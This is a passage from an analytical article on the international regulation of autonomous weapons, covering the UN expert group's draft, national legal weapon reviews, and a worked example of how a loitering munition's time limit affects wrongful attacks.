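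Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiating an instrument. That is more than twice the 76 in Human Rights Watch's count, perhaps because supporting an "instrument" is easier than supporting a binding one.

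The text is not currently binding. Türkiye accepted the September report on the express understanding that it created no new legal obligations, and said that the GGE's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. If the experts recommend a protocol and governments adopt it at the end of 2028, ratification will take more time. Amended Protocol II took about two and a half years to come into force, and at that pace a new protocol would take effect in mid-2031.

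### Reviewing a weapon or reviewing a mission

Until then, the main legal check on a new weapon is a review by the state itself. The December text asks states to determine whether a weapon's use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The final report also appears to refer to legal reviews, since Türkiye insisted in its remarks that each state conduct them according to its own obligations. American reviews follow Pentagon rules intended to make any autonomous function comply with the basic principles of IHL.

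The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows a reviewer to approve a weapon with conditions, and a single-mission weapon needs them more than most. A Harpy, for example, would surely be lawful in some places, such as a desert with one enemy radar and no civilians, so it will pass review as a type. The useful part of the review would be a list of launch conditions covering how recently someone must have checked the area, which other forces use the same type of radar, and how long those answers stay valid. The list would put the planning assumptions in writing, since the weapon's settings contain only the limits.

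The people who program the mission need to know these conditions. The December text calls for guidance and training on a weapon's capabilities and limitations. In 1991, units drove through minefields they had not been told about, which shows why a brief mention in a manual is not enough.

Software updates make a weapon's legal review harder to keep current. The December text would also have states review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A unit that retrains its drones' recognition network every week would produce 52 networks a year, and lawyers are unlikely to review them all. A state could instead approve a fixed set of tests for every new network, including tests on ordinary traffic, and send a network back to the lawyers only if it fails one.

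Changes outside the weapon may make a previously lawful strike unlawful. If families return to a village inside the search area, for example, nothing triggers a new review, because the weapon is the same as when the reviewer approved it.

### A timer and the first attack

A stopping mechanism limits how long a weapon stays dangerous, but it does not determine whether the weapon's first attack is lawful. If the weapon can attack only once, there are no later attacks for the mechanism to prevent.

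Suppose a loitering munition attacks the first object that fits its target profile, and destroys itself if it finds no match within its time limit. In this example, which uses invented numbers, proper targets appear in its area at random an average of 0.3 times an hour, and other objects that fit the profile appear an average of 0.1 times an hour.

| Time limit | Attacks a proper target | Attacks a wrong one | Destroys itself | Share of attacks that are wrong |
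|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 9% | 3% | 88% | 25% |
| 2 hours | 41% | 14% | 45% | 25% |
| 9 hours | 73% | 24% | 3% | 25% |

The last column doesn't change. If *r* is the hourly rate at which proper targets turn up, *w* is the rate for wrong ones and *T* is the time limit in hours, the chance of a wrong attack is

*w* / (*w* + *r*) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*w* + *r*)*T*</sup>)

The time limit affects the chance that the weapon attacks anything at all (the second factor), but not the share of attacks that are wrong (the first factor).

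In this example, a short time limit cuts the chance that a launch hits a wrong target from 24 per cent to 3 per cent. It also cuts the chance of hitting a proper target in the same proportion, so an army that still wants the target destroyed will launch more weapons. Eight separate 20-minute missions produce on average 0.75 hits on proper targets and 0.25 on wrong ones, almost the same as one nine-hour mission.

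The calculation assumes that wrong targets turn up at a steady rate, but they are rarer for a while after a planner has checked the area. A 20-minute mission can end before that check goes out of date. Eight short missions also allow eight checks, and looking again before each launch reduces the share of wrong attacks. If planners program all eight missions in the morning and look only once, the short timer helps very little.

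Measures B to E can therefore all hold during an attack that should never have happened. For example, a weapon might have a 20-minute limit, a defined perimeter, parameters it cannot change and a self-destruct mechanism that never fails. The perimeter contains a neutral country's radar that the planners didn't know about. The weapon finds and destroys the radar in the third minute, so the self-destruct mechanism is never triggered.

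Whether that attack was lawful depends on what the planners did beforehand. IHL requires parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises. One precaution is to verify, as far as feasible, that a target is a military objective. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) connects this duty to the GGE's draft. In the longer legal paper behind it, Sari (2026) examines what the duty requires when a weapon selects the target, and mentions the Harpy and the Harop among existing systems.

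An operator who marks a lorry as a target can examine that lorry. Before launching a Harpy, its crew can at most verify that every radar of the chosen type likely to transmit in the area during the search is a lawful target. If the law accepts this kind of verification, its quality depends on how much the crew know about the area and how old their information is. If the law requires each individual target to be verified, a weapon that selects its target after contact with its crew has ended can comply only if its own sensors count as verification, and a radar seeker detects only the radar's signal.

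Russia's argument that existing law is enough has some merit here, because the duty to take precautions already applies to the first attack and a clause about self-destruction adds nothing to it. But existing law leaves each government to decide how much checking is enough for a nine-hour search, and a government that has bought the weapon has an interest in setting a lenient standard. Among the proposals before the GGE, the ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature, which governments had dropped by July, would do the most to keep the first attack from hitting the wrong object, because fewer wrong objects would fit the target profile.
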